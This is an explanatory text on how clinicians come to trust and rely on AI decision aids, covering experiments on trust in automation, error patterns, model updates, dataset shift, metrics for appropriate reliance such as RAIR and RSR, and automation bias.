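- Dependability is the extent to which people can rely on the machine as a whole, and not just on particular things it does.
- Faith is the expectation that the machine will perform in future situations that its past behaviour says nothing about.

Muir expected trust to develop in three stages. A nurse might first notice that a sepsis score always rises when a patient's temperature and heart rate go up together. After some months, she may count on the score without thinking about which signs drive it. Finally, she may have faith in it, expecting it to work for an infection the hospital has never seen.

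A system can be predictable in this sense without being right. The patterned system is predictable on pregnant patients because a clinician who knows it can predict that its advice will be wrong. That clinician has no reason to rely on it for those patients, and should be wary of trusting it for any group on which nobody has tested it.

### The pasteurising plant

Muir and Moray (1996) tested the account in *Trust in automation. Part II* with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Operators could leave a pump to an automatic controller or set it by hand, and they rated their trust in the controller after each session.

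Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. They used the automation when they trusted it, did the job by hand when they distrusted it, and watched it less closely the more they trusted it. Their ratings changed little with experience, with a few exceptions.

According to Lee, trust tended to grow as operators went on using a pump that worked perfectly or had a constant error, but not one whose error varied. This is probably because people can correct for a constant error. If a pump always runs 10 per cent faster than requested, an operator who wants 22 litres a second can ask for 20. If the pump's rate varies randomly around the requested rate, no adjustment will cancel the error. Lee and See found the same pattern in other experiments on lasting faults, where trust declined until operators understood the fault and had learned to accommodate it.

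Muir and Moray also found, less encouragingly for the patterned system, that any sign of incompetence lowered trust significantly, even when the plant's overall performance was unaffected. Distrust in one function of a component also spread to another function of the same component, though not to separate components. Similarly, a doctor who discovers that a program performs very poorly with pregnant patients might stop using it for everyone, and would then get 800 decisions right instead of a possible 980.

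Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability, which reversed the order Muir had predicted. Lee and See explain the reversal by what the operators knew at each point. The operators had read what the automation was for before they saw it do anything, so at first they could judge it only by its purpose. On this view, the three elements are different kinds of evidence, and people use whichever kind they have. A clinician who first hears of a system from a launch email is in much the same position as those operators.

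### A replication that found something else

Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, reprogrammed the plant, followed the original procedure and found neither order. Dependability was the best predictor of overall trust throughout. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of the original study and gives its outcome as "failed".

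Lee's thesis of the year before describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Twelve male students at a Japanese university took part, and the analysis left out three who had let the plant crash. The remaining nine worked through nine versions of the plant, in which the pump and the display could each be accurate, have a constant error or have a variable error. They left the pump on automatic about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent in the original study. Lee suggests that people had become more used to automation since the 1980s, or that the students lacked confidence in their ability to run the pump.

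Nine people are too few to settle which element matters most, especially since ratings of predictability and dependability rose and fell together. The wording of the questionnaire may also have favoured dependability. It measured dependability by asking how far operators could count on the pump to do its job, and overall trust by asking how far they trusted the pump. These questions are nearly the same, so the answers were likely to match. Lee's later experiments, with engineering students at the same plant and with drivers in a simulator, also generally supported dependability as the most important element, but they used versions of the same questionnaire.

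The replication also failed to reproduce the finding about faults. The students' trust rose over successive runs with the exact pump and with the variable one (from 76.9 to 80.4 out of 100 for the variable one), but did not clearly rise with the constant error. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people come to accept foreseeable faults, because the errors differed in size. The constant error put the pump 10 per cent off, while the variable one typically put it only about 2 per cent off. The students also pasteurised less of the milk with the constant error (91 per cent against 95), which gave them some reason not to trust the pump more. Several of them never worked out what kinds of fault the pump had, and an operator who has not noticed that an error is constant cannot correct for it.

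### From pumps to patients

Simulated plants of this kind keep the essential parts of a real task and remove the complications, so researchers can introduce a fault and see exactly what its effects are. They are a reasonable way to learn that people can adapt to a steady fault once they understand it, but a poor guide to how quickly clinicians would adapt. An operator sees the result of each setting within the session, while a doctor may never learn whether the advice was right.

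The pump also did the work itself. Lee and See point out that operators who switch to manual control can no longer see how such automation would have performed, which may be one reason trust does not fully recover when the automation improves. Clinicians can keep reading advice without following it, so they may notice if it improves. In this respect, trust in an adviser should be easier to repair.

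People's backgrounds also affect their trust in automation. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. Lee cites a study of professional railway operators which found that predictability was important, as it had not been in the experiment with students, and suggests that the sense of risk may explain the difference. Neither study involved medicine, but both are reasons not to assume that intensive-care nurses build trust in the same order as undergraduates running a virtual milk plant.

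### Learning where a system fails

The pasteurising experiments varied the faults of a pump. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) is closer to the clinical problem because it varied the pattern of an adviser's mistakes. It studies people's mental models of a system, meaning their beliefs about when the system is right or wrong.

Workers hired online played a game in which objects passed along an assembly line and an adviser called Marvin judged whether each was defective. The worker could accept Marvin's answer or press a button to compute the right one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and computing earned nothing. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only when Marvin was more than 80 per cent likely to be right, by the rule given earlier for unchecked advice. The researchers generated the correct answers at random, so workers could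 not learn to judge the objects themselves and could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

One worker, for example, learned only gradually that Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After an expensive mistake, the worker began to overrule Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting wrong answers about small blue ones. The worker later learned to overrule those too, made another mistake on a red one, and finally realised that colour was irrelevant. Most of the worker's wrong decisions came in the first 45 rounds.

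The researchers varied the complexity of the rule that determined Marvin's errors. A simple rule made Marvin wrong about, for example, objects that were both red and square, while a more complex one also made it wrong about objects that were both small and circular. Workers earned more with the simple rule. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, since any of these might have been part of the rule.

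To vary the randomness of Marvin's errors, the researchers changed how reliably the rule predicted them. In some versions, Marvin was always right outside the group the rule picked out, but wrong only 85 or 70 per cent of the time inside it. The share of workers making the best choice still rose during the game, though they learned less easily when the errors were more random. In another version, Marvin was wrong 85 per cent of the time inside the group and 15 per cent outside it. Workers hardly improved in this version, and the share making the best choice stayed close to half.

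Bansal and colleagues conclude that equally accurate systems can produce different results when people use them. The experiments support this, with two reservations. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter of the workers to exclude careless ones, which probably also removed some who had tried and failed to learn the pattern. Workers also had less to gain from learning the boundary when errors occurred on both sides of it. In that case, accepting Marvin's answer outside the group earned an average of only 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when Marvin was always right there. Some workers may have decided that computing every answer was nearly as good and much safer.

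Errors can also look random to a clinician when they are not. A system may use facts that the clinician does not see, such as how often nurses recorded a patient's pulse overnight. Two patients who seem identical at the bedside may then get different advice, one correctly and one incorrectly, for no reason the clinician could discover. Other errors do involve chance, either because the outcome itself is partly random or because the clinician is using a language model whose answers vary from run to run.

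Even a simple pattern of errors may take a clinician years to find. The workers saw an object every few seconds and learned at once whether Marvin had been right. The doctor in the earlier example learned only 26 outcomes a year, and if one patient in ten is pregnant, only two or three of those would be for pregnant patients. It makes more sense for the developer or the hospital to look for the pattern in pooled records and tell all the clinicians.

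Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers consider the pattern of errors when choosing between models, and sometimes accept a slightly less accurate model whose mistakes are easier to foresee. Evidence is still limited on how far to take this. According to *Navigating AI Errors*, a July 2026 conference paper, little earlier research had compared patterns of AI error.

### Updates that undo what users have learned

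An update to a system can invalidate what clinicians have learned about its weaknesses. In a separate 2019 paper, Bansal and colleagues called an update backward compatible to the extent that the new version is still right where the old one was right. They found that a more accurate version could make people's decisions worse if it was not compatible with the old one.

Suppose an update to the patterned system corrects its advice for pregnant patients but introduces mistakes for 60 patients with kidney failure, none of whom is pregnant. Accuracy rises from 90 to 94 per cent, but a clinician who has not heard about the change will keep deciding alone for the pregnant patients and following the advice for everyone else, including those with kidney failure.

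| Version | Right if always followed | Right with the old habits | Right once the new pattern is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 900 | 980 | – |
| New | 940 | 920 | 988 |

The update eventually helps, but until the clinician learns about the kidney patients, 60 fewer people get the right decision than before. The loss comes entirely from advice that used to be right. If the update had corrected the advice on pregnancy and changed nothing else, the clinician would still have made the right decision for 980 people with the old habits, and for all 1,000 after learning of the correction.

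Developers can reduce the problem by training the new version with an extra penalty for mistakes that the old version did not make. This may make it somewhat less accurate, and if clinicians will use the system for years, the more accurate version may be worth a difficult month or two. Telling users which kinds of patient now get different advice would also help. A notice that accuracy has risen from 90 to 94 per cent would, if anything, encourage the clinician to follow the wrong advice about kidney failure.

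### When the patients change

A clinician's trust in a system can become misplaced even if the software doesn't change. Suppose the clinician takes the old version of the patterned system to a hospital where 300 patients in every 1,000 are pregnant. The system treats each kind of patient as before, but it is now right only 70 per cent of the time. A clinician who remembers it as right 90 per cent of the time, and always follows it, will get 700 decisions right, fewer than the 800 they would have got right without it. A clinician who knows about the problem with pregnancy will get 940 right. Knowing where the errors fall is therefore more useful at a new hospital than knowing how many there were at the old one.

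That knowledge also fails if the signs of a disease come to mean something different. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a sepsis alert at the University of Michigan's hospital, supplied by the records company Epic. In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the alert began giving false alarms, and the hospital's committee on clinical AI deactivated it. The pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, because many patients now had fevers caused by a virus. A nurse who had learned over several years when to take the alert seriously would have learned it from a different mix of patients.

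This case was extreme, and it was unusually visible because staff notice when an alarm keeps going off. If a change in the patients had made the system miss cases of sepsis, no alert would have appeared. To detect this, somebody would have had to compare the alerts with the patients who turned out to have sepsis, and to keep doing so long after staff had come to trust the system.

A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy could miss a change in which patients the system gets wrong. If an update moved the patterned system's 100 errors from pregnant patients to 100 patients with kidney failure, the system would still be 90 per cent accurate, but clinicians who kept to their old habits would make 880 right decisions instead of 980. To catch this, the hospital would have to count errors separately for each kind of patient, including kinds for which the system had never made errors before.

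## Matching reliance to a system's actual accuracy

A hospital that counts a system's errors for each kind of patient has a fair idea of what the system can do. The doctors and nurses who use it may believe something quite different, and their beliefs affect how they use its advice. Lee and See distinguish several ways trust can fail to match a machine's abilities.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

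Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. If a sepsis alert is right one time in five, a nurse who believes that four alerts in five are true trusts it too much, and may ask for antibiotics without examining the patient first. A colleague who believes that only one in fifty is true trusts it too little, and may silence an alert that warranted a bedside visit. Lee and See call these errors overtrust and distrust.

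Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between higher and lower levels of capability. A doctor might use three programs that read heart tracings, chest X-rays and skin photographs, and are right 95, 80 and 65 per cent of the time, respectively. If the doctor expects each to be right about 80 per cent of the time, the trust is correct on average but has almost no resolution. The doctor will doubt the heart readings too much and the skin readings too little.

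Functional specificity is the degree to which a person trusts individual functions of a system rather than the system as a whole. A doctor who has checked fifty drug doses from a chatbot and found them all correct has some evidence of how accurate it is on doses. If the doctor then accepts its estimate of a patient's stroke risk because those doses were correct, the doctor's trust lacks functional specificity.

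Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes in capability over time or between situations. A score that predicts deterioration from blood tests and nurses' notes may be inaccurate for a patient who arrived an hour ago, when the record is almost empty, but accurate by the next morning. A nurse who trusts it equally at both times will trust it too much at first or too little later, even if her trust is about right on average.

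People can match their trust to a machine's ability without being suspicious of machines in general. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability was constant, while people who scored low detected 18.7 per cent. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, though they leave this for further research.

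### Why 90 per cent accuracy does not call for 90 per cent reliance

A clinician with well-calibrated trust expects a system that is 90 per cent accurate to be right nine times in ten. This does not mean that the clinician should follow nine in ten of its recommendations.

Suppose a system is right in 90 per cent of cases, and a clinician answering a yes-or-no question has no information except its advice. Rejecting the advice then means giving the opposite answer. A clinician who follows the advice in a random 90 per cent of cases will be right in 81 per cent of all cases by following correct advice (0.9 × 0.9) and in another 1 per cent by rejecting wrong advice (0.1 × 0.1), for a total of 82 per cent. A clinician who always follows the advice will be right in 90 per cent.

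More generally, if the system's accuracy is *a* and the clinician follows a random share *q* of its advice, the clinician is right

*qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)

of the time. Whenever *a* is above one half, this increases with *q*, so the best choice is to follow everything. Having an opinion to fall back on makes random rejection less harmful but does not make it useful. A clinician who is right 85 per cent of the time alone, and decides alone in a random tenth of cases, will be right 89.5 per cent of the time.

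In Lee and See's diagram of trust against capability, good calibration is a diagonal line. On the same diagram, the best rate of following unchecked advice would jump from 0% to 100% at the threshold derived earlier, *L*/(*G* + *L*). Two clinicians can therefore have the same, correct level of trust in a system and still be right to act differently, because a mistake would harm one's patients more than the other's.

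Checking a random sample of recommendations makes sense. A clinician who checks one in ten will learn how accurate the system is, and the only drawback is the time spent checking.

### What it takes to reject one recommendation

Only information about the particular case can justify rejecting some of a good system's advice while following the rest, and that information has to be stronger than one might expect.

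Of 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations from a 90 per cent accurate system, 100 are wrong. Suppose the patient's blood tests are out of date in 60 of those 100 cases, but in only 90 of the 900 where the advice is correct. Out-of-date tests are then six times as common among the wrong recommendations (60 per cent against 10). But a clinician who reversed the advice whenever the tests were out of date would correct 60 mistakes and introduce 90 new ones, reducing the number of correct decisions from 900 to 870. If only 45 of the correct recommendations came with out-of-date tests, reversing the advice would instead raise the total to 915.

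When a system is 90 per cent accurate, its correct recommendations outnumber its wrong ones by nine to one, and a clinician's reason for overruling it has to be strong enough to outweigh those odds. For a system that is 99 per cent accurate, the odds are 99 to one, so the reason has to be much stronger.

A clinician who disagrees with a more accurate system usually shouldn't overrule it for that reason alone, as in the earlier example of a doctor who is right 85 per cent of the time. But doctors are surer of some opinions than of others. On questions where the doctor is right 95 per cent of the time, and makes mistakes unrelated to the system's, the doctor will disagree 19 times as often when the advice is wrong as when it is right, and should then overrule the system.

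These figures are based on the assumptions that both kinds of mistake are equally bad and that the doctor cannot investigate further. A sign too weak to justify rejecting the advice will often justify a phone call or another blood test.

### Two rates for two kinds of mistake

A useful measure of reliance should therefore depend on which recommendations people reject, and not just on how many. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of rates for experiments in which people answer a question alone, see the advice, and answer again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates them as formulas, which in words are:

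- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person ends with the right answer, out of those where the first answer was wrong and the advice was correct.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person ends with the right answer, out of those where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

Both rates leave out cases where the person's initial answer and the system's advice were both right or both wrong. Someone who followed the advice in a random 70 per cent of the remaining cases would have a RAIR of 70 per cent and an RSR of 30 per cent. The two rates always add up to 100 per cent when someone follows advice at random, so a higher total suggests that the person can tell good advice from bad to some extent.

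### Forty-six physicians and a system that cites its sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both rates in 46 physicians who treat skin disease. The physicians came from 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions.

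Their adviser was CORA, a program that searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook and passes what it finds to a language model, which chooses an answer and lists the passages it used. The researchers used Llama-4 Scout as the language model because a clinic could run it on its own computers and keep the version fixed. GPT-5 was more accurate when they tested the models alone, so the results do not come from the best system available in 2026.

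For each question, the physician first answered unaided. The physician then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted, marked each passage as supporting or not supporting CORA's answer, and then kept or changed the original choice. Nobody told the physicians whether CORA was right.

Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. The published counts imply this breakdown:

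| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

When the physicians' first answer was wrong and the system's advice was right, they switched to the advice in 110 of 171 cases, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 64.3 per cent. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 64.6 per cent. The two rates would add up to 100 per cent if the physicians had switched equally often in both situations. They add up to 129 per cent, so the physicians did distinguish between good and bad advice.

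But the physicians did not do this well enough to improve on CORA. It was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5 per cent), while they ended with 608 right answers. In the 219 cases where only CORA or only the physician was right at first, CORA was right 171 times, and the physicians finished with 141 right answers. They also abandoned six right answers that CORA agreed with, perhaps because a passage misled them or they clicked on the wrong option.

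This does not make the physicians unreasonable, because they had no way of knowing how accurate CORA was. CORA was probably more accurate in this study than it would be on a ward. The study included only questions for which the program classified the material it found as sufficient (45.5 per cent of the original set), and most of these came from examination question banks.

The study had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from physicians thinking about each question twice. The last row of the table gives reason to doubt that this explains much of the improvement, because physicians corrected none of their 44 mistakes when CORA was also wrong. But those may have been the hardest questions, and CORA's wrong answers may have discouraged physicians from reconsidering their own.

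### When a citation seems to support the answer

The physicians' use of CORA's advice depended heavily on what they thought of its citations:

| Physician's view of the citations | Correct advice adopted (RAIR) | Wrong advice resisted (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Paying attention to the citations was sensible. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and CORA was right on 92.9 per cent of the questions where most of them saw a supporting citation, compared with 65.8 per cent of the others. However, a cited passage can discuss the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is correct. When a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

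Physicians would have given more right answers by following CORA, with or without apparent support, although the figures seem to show good judgement when support was missing and poor judgement when it was present. In the 75 cases where physicians saw no support and either they or CORA, but not both, had initially been right, CORA was right 50 times. The physicians resisted nearly all of the wrong advice in this group, but they also failed to adopt 33 of the 50 correct answers and ended with 40 right. With apparent support, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases and the physicians in 101. A missing citation was therefore a good reason to check CORA's answer, but not enough reason to reject it outright.

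The study's title says that language models "lead to false reliance", which is a stronger claim than this part of the evidence supports. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician who already found the answer convincing may have been quicker to see support for it. The sample is also small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the RSR of 35 per cent runs from 17 to 53 per cent. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge both problems and propose an experiment that would vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately.

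### Corrections and spoiled answers

The physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. The net effect would be harmful only if the harm from each new error were more than 4.8 times the benefit of each correction (110 divided by 23).

Chanda and colleagues regard abandoning a right answer as the more dangerous kind of error. The reason is not obvious, since a patient who gets the wrong treatment is equally badly off whether it was the doctor's first thought or second. The ratio could still be high if the spoiled answers concerned more serious diseases. For example, most corrections might have changed the choice of cream for eczema, while several spoiled answers missed a melanoma. The study does not report how serious the mistakes were.

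The same counts show which policy would have been best at different ratios. Always following CORA would have corrected 171 answers and spoiled 48. If a spoiled answer costs less than about 2.4 times what a correction gains, that is better than what the physicians did. Between 2.4 and 4.8, the physicians' more cautious approach is better, and above 4.8 they would have done best without CORA. (All 23 spoiled answers count here, including the six that CORA's advice would have preserved.)

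### The same decisions, scored differently

Researchers disagree about how to define appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it. Ten used RAIR and RSR or the ideas behind them. Another ten used an older definition, which counts every wrong final decision as over-reliance if the advice was wrong and under-reliance if it was correct.

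The two approaches give very different results for CORA:

| Approach | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Older definition | 61 of 92 (66%) | 67 of 644 (10%) |
| Cases where only one was right at first | 17 of 48 (35%) | 61 of 171 (36%) |

Most of the difference in over-reliance comes from the 44 cases in which the physician and CORA were both wrong. The older definition counts them all as over-reliance, although the physicians had made these mistakes before they saw any advice, and some may have chosen a different wrong answer from CORA's. But leaving these cases out can hide harm, because wrong advice that confirms a physician's mistake may stop the physician from reconsidering it or ordering another test. Two of the 22 experiments used a third approach, which counts such cases as harmful reliance.

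Raees and Papangelis also found eight experiments that reported how often people agreed with the system, and eight that reported how often they switched to its answer. Neither measure shows whether the reliance was appropriate, because neither separates correct advice from incorrect advice.

A score that takes correctness into account can still mislead if it combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong. When most of the advice is right, people can raise the combined score simply by following more of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to a system's advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent of the time) as without (40.0 per cent), and there was no evidence that explanations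 made them better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

### Wrong answers trusted, and trusted answers wrong

The rate of trusted mistakes depends on what the count is divided by. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave three physicians 315 cases that included medical images. For each case, a physician ranked answers that the researchers had collected in June 2025 from GPT-o3 with tools such as literature search, GPT-o3 without the tools, and GPT-4o. The researchers counted an answer as trusted if the physician ranked it first.

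With its tools, GPT-o3 gave 205 wrong answers, and physicians ranked 49 of them first. Yan and colleagues report this as 23.9 per cent over-reliance, meaning the share of wrong answers that physicians trusted. A doctor about to act on a trusted answer would want to know the share of trusted answers that are wrong. Physicians ranked this model first in 154 cases, so that share is 49 out of 154, or 32 per cent.

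The choice of measure affects how the models compare. Without tools, GPT-o3 had an over-reliance rate of 27.4 per cent (67 of 245 wrong answers), only slightly higher than with them. But about two-thirds of its trusted answers were wrong, twice the share for the version with tools. This gap is much wider partly because the tools raised the model's accuracy from 22 to 35 per cent. The share of trusted answers that are wrong depends on the model's overall accuracy, just as a test's positive predictive value depends on the base rate.

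The rankings also probably didn't measure trust. The physicians had to put one answer first even if they would not have used any of the three. If all three were wrong, the one ranked first still counted as over-reliance, and if two were correct, at least one of those counted as unfairly distrusted. The study is better evidence of which model the physicians preferred than of whether they would have acted on its advice.

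### Judging decisions by their results

RAIR and RSR both depend on which answer was correct, which a clinician finds out only afterwards, if at all. If advice has a 60 per cent chance of being right, but following it when it is wrong would do four times as much harm as following it when it is right would do good, a doctor who rejects it has made a sensible decision. Researchers will still count that decision as under-reliance in the six cases out of ten where the advice turns out to be right.

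Chanda and colleagues write that well-calibrated reliance would push both rates towards 100 per cent, but that would be possible only if physicians had enough information to recognise every mistake. In the earlier example, the doctor is right 85 per cent of the time and the system 90 per cent. If the doctor is equally sure of every answer, knows nothing else about the cases and considers all mistakes equally bad, the best policy is to follow the system whenever they disagree. This gives a RAIR of 100 per cent and an RSR of zero, the pattern Chanda and colleagues associate with automation bias, the tendency to follow wrong advice because a machine gave it.

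The two rates remain useful for comparing designs. If two groups of doctors see the same cases and advice, and one group is higher on both rates, its display or training probably helped. But a low RSR alone does not show that a doctor used poor judgement.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a measure that deals with part of this problem. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the system. They then compare the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information. The shortfall has two parts:

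- Reliance loss comes from following the system too often or too rarely. It is the difference between the ideal result and the best result anyone could get while following the system as often as this person did.
- Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions. It is the difference between that second result and what the person actually achieved.

The results for CORA show how this works. A perfect chooser, who always picked the right answer when either the physician or CORA had it, would have made 692 right decisions. In the 219 cases where only one of them was right, the physicians took CORA's answer at most 127 times. A perfect chooser limited to 127 would have made 648 right decisions. The physicians made 608. So they lost about 44 decisions by following CORA too rarely and 40 by choosing the wrong occasions. (Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by the gap between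 the ideal and the better of the two advisers alone, here 692 − 644 = 48, so that they can compare different experiments.)

The method avoids a contradiction that Guo and colleagues found in earlier research. When people using a system do worse than the system alone, they seem to rely on it too little, yet the older definition often attributes their worse performance to over-reliance. For CORA, that definition gives 66 per cent over-reliance and 10 per cent under-reliance, although the physicians would have got more answers right by following CORA more.

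However, the perfect chooser effectively knows the right answers. Guo and colleagues treat this version as an upper limit and get a more cautious estimate by grouping similar cases. If no one could have used the physicians' information to get many more answers right than CORA's own 644, then the physicians' main fault was following CORA too rarely. The size of each loss therefore depends on what a sensible physician could have known, which researchers have to estimate.

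Guo and colleagues applied their method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission test questions with advice from a system about as accurate as they were. People followed the system somewhat too often, but nearly all of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Encouraging them to trust it less would have made almost no difference, because they needed help recognising its mistakes.

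In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, by contrast, the system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from their opinions. A hospital whose system outperforms its clinicians by that much should not expect them to improve on the advice by choosing when to follow it, however carefully they choose.

### Measuring behaviour and calling it trust

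To tell whether trust is calibrated, researchers have to measure both the trust and the system's ability. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers that tried to do this. Most often, the researchers compared trust in a more reliable system with trust in a less reliable one, and took higher trust in the better system as a sign of calibration. But people can trust the better system more and still overtrust both, for example if they expect 99 per cent accuracy from a system that is right 90 per cent of the time and 90 per cent from one that is right 60 per cent of the time. Studies that correlate trust with reliability can miss the same error.

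Eighteen of the papers compared people's behaviour with an ideal, for example by counting how many images they should have left to an automated aid. This can detect too much or too little reliance, but trust may not be the cause. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that people might rely on automation just to reduce their workload.

Watching how people use a system is a better way to measure their reliance on it than asking them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more reliance followed the advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so their answers accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed it.

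A simple way to measure calibration would be to ask clinicians how many of the next hundred recommendations they expect to be right, and compare the answer with the system's record. In Lee and See's terms, this would measure a belief rather than trust itself, which is an attitude. But the answer would be on the same scale as the system's record, unlike a rating from 1 to 7. Asking separately about different kinds of patient would also test resolution and specificity.

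Little of this research concerns clinicians. Only two of the 96 papers were medical. Wischnewski and colleagues noticed that many health studies did not qualify because they tried to increase trust without considering what the system could do. In the newer review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants. CORA's physicians are an exception, although they answered examination questions rather than treating patients.

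### Whether calibration is the right aim

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have applied trust calibration to decisions it does not suit. They imagine a hiker who consults an AI tool at a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. The tool correctly recommends the shorter path, which has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The advice was accurate and the hiker trusted it to the right degree, but the path's length was not all that mattered.

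In their view, calibration makes sense only if someone can say what the correct answer is, the standard for judging the system stays the same, and the options and goals are settled in advance. They call decisions that meet these conditions "small-world" problems. Many medical decisions do not meet them. An elderly patient with cancer may not know how much discomfort she would accept for a few more months of life, and the way a system describes chemotherapy may influence what she decides she wants. A doctor who asks which of two regimens is better may get a correct answer even though the more important question was whether to give chemotherapy at all.

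Benk and Sokol therefore want systems to recommend a choice and also help people work out their goals, their options and how to choose. They think a better formula such as Guo and colleagues' will not solve the problem, because it assumes that someone has already decided what counts as a good result.

High RAIR and RSR scores on multiple-choice questions are weak evidence of how well a doctor would use advice in a conversation about the end of life. But open-ended decisions usually include narrower questions that have answers. Before the patient with cancer can decide, she needs to know how likely the treatment is to prolong her life and how often it causes severe nausea. Her doctor still has to judge how much to trust a system's estimates of both.

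Doctors still need to know how far to trust a system when it helps to frame the decision. A system that lists a patient's options may leave one out, and a doctor who relies on the list may never notice. Benk and Sokol do not claim that trust is irrelevant, and they accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. They also admit that it is hard to judge a decision by how people reached it, since most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success. In medicine, a panel of specialists could judge whether a list of options was complete and whether the plan suited the patient's goals. But they might often disagree, as MYCIN's judges did about prescriptions, which are much easier to assess.

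## Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

Doctors who make a mistake despite having a system's advice have often either followed a wrong recommendation or dismissed a correct one, and the same doctor can easily do both in one afternoon. These errors tend to have different causes, so they are not simply the results of too much and too little trust. Doctors often follow wrong advice because they have stopped looking for evidence against it. They often ignore correct advice because it arrives among many false alarms or contradicts an opinion they already hold.

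### Why clinicians follow wrong advice

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, cites Mosier and colleagues, who defined automation bias as using a machine's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, as when software fails to mark a tumour on a mammogram and the radiologist misses it too. In a commission error, a person acts on an incorrect report. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a machine had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting.

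Omission errors happen partly because people search less once the software has reported nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked where readers looked. When the software missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent, and they looked less often and more briefly. This suggests that many of them were searching less, not just deferring to the software about something they had noticed.

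According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when the software classifies a case as normal. That makes sense, because a radiologist can check a marked finding by looking at one place, but checking a "normal" result means searching the whole image, which is the work the software was supposed to reduce.

Doctors also defer to the system when they are unsure. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice. In two of them, clinicians who disagreed with the system were more likely to switch to its answer if they had little confidence in their own. Switching is often sensible when the system is more accurate than the doctor, but it can go wrong when the same cases are hard for both. For example,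 a blurred X-ray may leave the doctor unsure and also make the software much less accurate than usual.

Following AI advice under time pressure can also be the right choice. In another study in the review, a time limit made unaided clinicians less accurate, but those who had AI advice relied on it and were as accurate as colleagues with no time limit.

High past accuracy also discourages checking. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and at the end of a shift. Suppose a doctor checks 80 per cent of the recommendations from a system that is 90 per cent accurate, and checking always reveals a mistake. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong and the doctor misses 20 of them. If the system improves to 99 per cent accuracy and the doctor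 checks only 10 per cent of its recommendations, the doctor misses 9 of the 10 mistakes.

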